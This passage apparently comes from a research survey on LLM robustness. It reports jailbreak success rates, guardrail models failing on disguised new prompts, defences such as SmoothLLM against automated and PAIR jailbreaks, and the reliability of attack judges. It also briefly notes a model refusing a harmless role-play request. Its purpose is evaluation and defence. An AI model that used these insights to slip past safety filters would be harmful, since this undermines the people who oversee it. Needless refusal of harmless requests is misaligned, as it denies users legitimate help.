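The first attack had success rates of 2%, 14%, 58%, 16%, 10% and 44% against Llama 2 7B. The standard deviation of these rates is 0.20, so the indicator is 0.60. The indicator for Vicuna-7B was 0.977, close to the maximum of 1, because the attack succeeded at least 94% of the time in every setting. The indicator therefore means little without the success rates.

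These results fit neither definition of error exactly. If an attacker has no control over the system prompt and each setting is equally likely, the expected success rate on Llama 2 7B is the average, 24%. An attacker who can choose among several products built on the model can reach 58%. The usual test, with no persona, would give 2%. All three figures could be too low for an attacker who knows the system prompt, because the attacks were not adapted to each persona. The tests covered only older open models, so the size of the effect on current commercial models is unknown.

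### Safety filters on new prompts

Guardrail models, which screen prompts for harm, can fail on unfamiliar material too. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten of them on prompts from public collections and on 145 new prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, but it scored 91.0% on the public prompts and 33.8% on the new ones, a gap of 57.2 points. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest gap, at 6.5 points.

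Young suggests that some guardrails had been trained on the public prompts. If so, their high scores partly reflect memorization, and the new prompts better measure how well the guardrails work. But the new prompts were also deliberately harder, and many disguised harmful requests as research or corporate work, so the gap in scores reflects both unfamiliarity and disguise.

The mix of prompts probably widened the gap as well. Only 10 of the new prompts were harmless, while the public set apparently included the study's 500 harmless conversations, since Qwen3Guard's two scores combine to its overall 85.3% only if those are counted there. Harmless prompts raise a permissive filter's score. Some Llama Guard models passed 97% to 99% of them but caught only 4.5% to 21.8% of the harmful ones. Comparing only the detection rates for harmful prompts would have been fairer.

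A change of dataset can have a smaller effect. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) describes a detector that reads a model's internal states. After training on one collection of prompts, it scored 4 to 8 points lower on others. The 100-point scale combines the share of harmful prompts the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The studies used different detectors and measures, but the comparison suggests that unfamiliarity alone may not account for 57 points.

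### Which remedies carry over

Broader safety training should help with both problems when an attack relies on an unfamiliar format. Teaching a model to refuse harmful requests in more languages and encodings protects ordinary users and closes a gap that attackers could use. It does less about competing objectives, and training against one kind of attack may not carry over to others. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack in Wei and colleagues' tests, apparently after training against them, but other attacks still worked. The model also refused a harmless request written in a role-play format.

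Matching demonstrations helped GPT-3.5 with biblical-style reviews, and an application could retrieve such demonstrations automatically. But an attacker who can edit the collection they come from could then insert adversarial text into the prompt, so this remedy for unfamiliar inputs can expose the model to adversarial ones.

Some defences make ordinary inputs less familiar. Robey describes SmoothLLM, which makes several copies of a prompt and randomly changes some characters in each. It gets a response to every copy, checks whether most responses are jailbroken, and returns one that agrees with the majority. This works well against attack strings found by automated search, which are brittle. Changing 10% of the characters in such a string cut its success rate to below 1%, from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2.

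If each altered copy blocks the attack with probability α, then the chance that at least half of N copies block it is

Σ from t = N/2 to N of C(N, t) · α^t · (1 − α)^(N − t)

for even N. With α = 0.8 and ten copies, the defence works 99.4% of the time. With α = 0.3, it works only 15% of the time, which is worse than using one copy. The method therefore suits attacks that fall apart when the text changes, but not necessarily those that persuade the model in plain language. Against PAIR, in which another model writes fluent jailbreaks, SmoothLLM only halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4.

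Randomly changing characters in a prompt doesn't help a model understand unfamiliar inputs, and it can make the model less accurate on familiar ones. When a method altered 5% of the characters in each of 20 copies of a prompt, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. A variant of the method that answers the original prompt when the altered copies seem safe avoided this kind of loss on an instruction-following test.

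### How recent evaluations separate the two

The *aiXamine* evaluation scores models separately on edited text, jailbreaks and unfamiliar styles, and reports how much each model's results vary within a test. On average, a model's best and worst categories differed by 47.0 points for jailbreaks and 13.6 for unfamiliar styles. Deniz and colleagues conclude that resisting one kind of jailbreak is almost no guarantee of resisting another. An average over jailbreak types is therefore a poor predictor of how well an attacker will do when free to choose the type.

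The style score is based only on the restyled film reviews of 2023. Those reviews have been public for three years, so newer models may have trained on them. If so, the reviews are no longer unfamiliar inputs for those models.

The same distinction applies to other kinds of model. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) distinguishes natural variation, such as accents and background noise, from sounds altered to change the model's behaviour. It also has separate categories for harmless rewording and for long recordings, which can cause errors without an attacker.

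The automated judges that score attacks can also receive unfamiliar inputs. Developers usually check them on ordinary harmful and harmless answers, but a successful attack can produce garbled or oddly formatted text. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges that do well in these checks may not do well on such answers. For Llama 3.1 8B's responses, even the average score of several judges did not clearly track human ratings. To measure how often an attack succeeds, evaluators therefore have to check the judge on answers that the attack produced.
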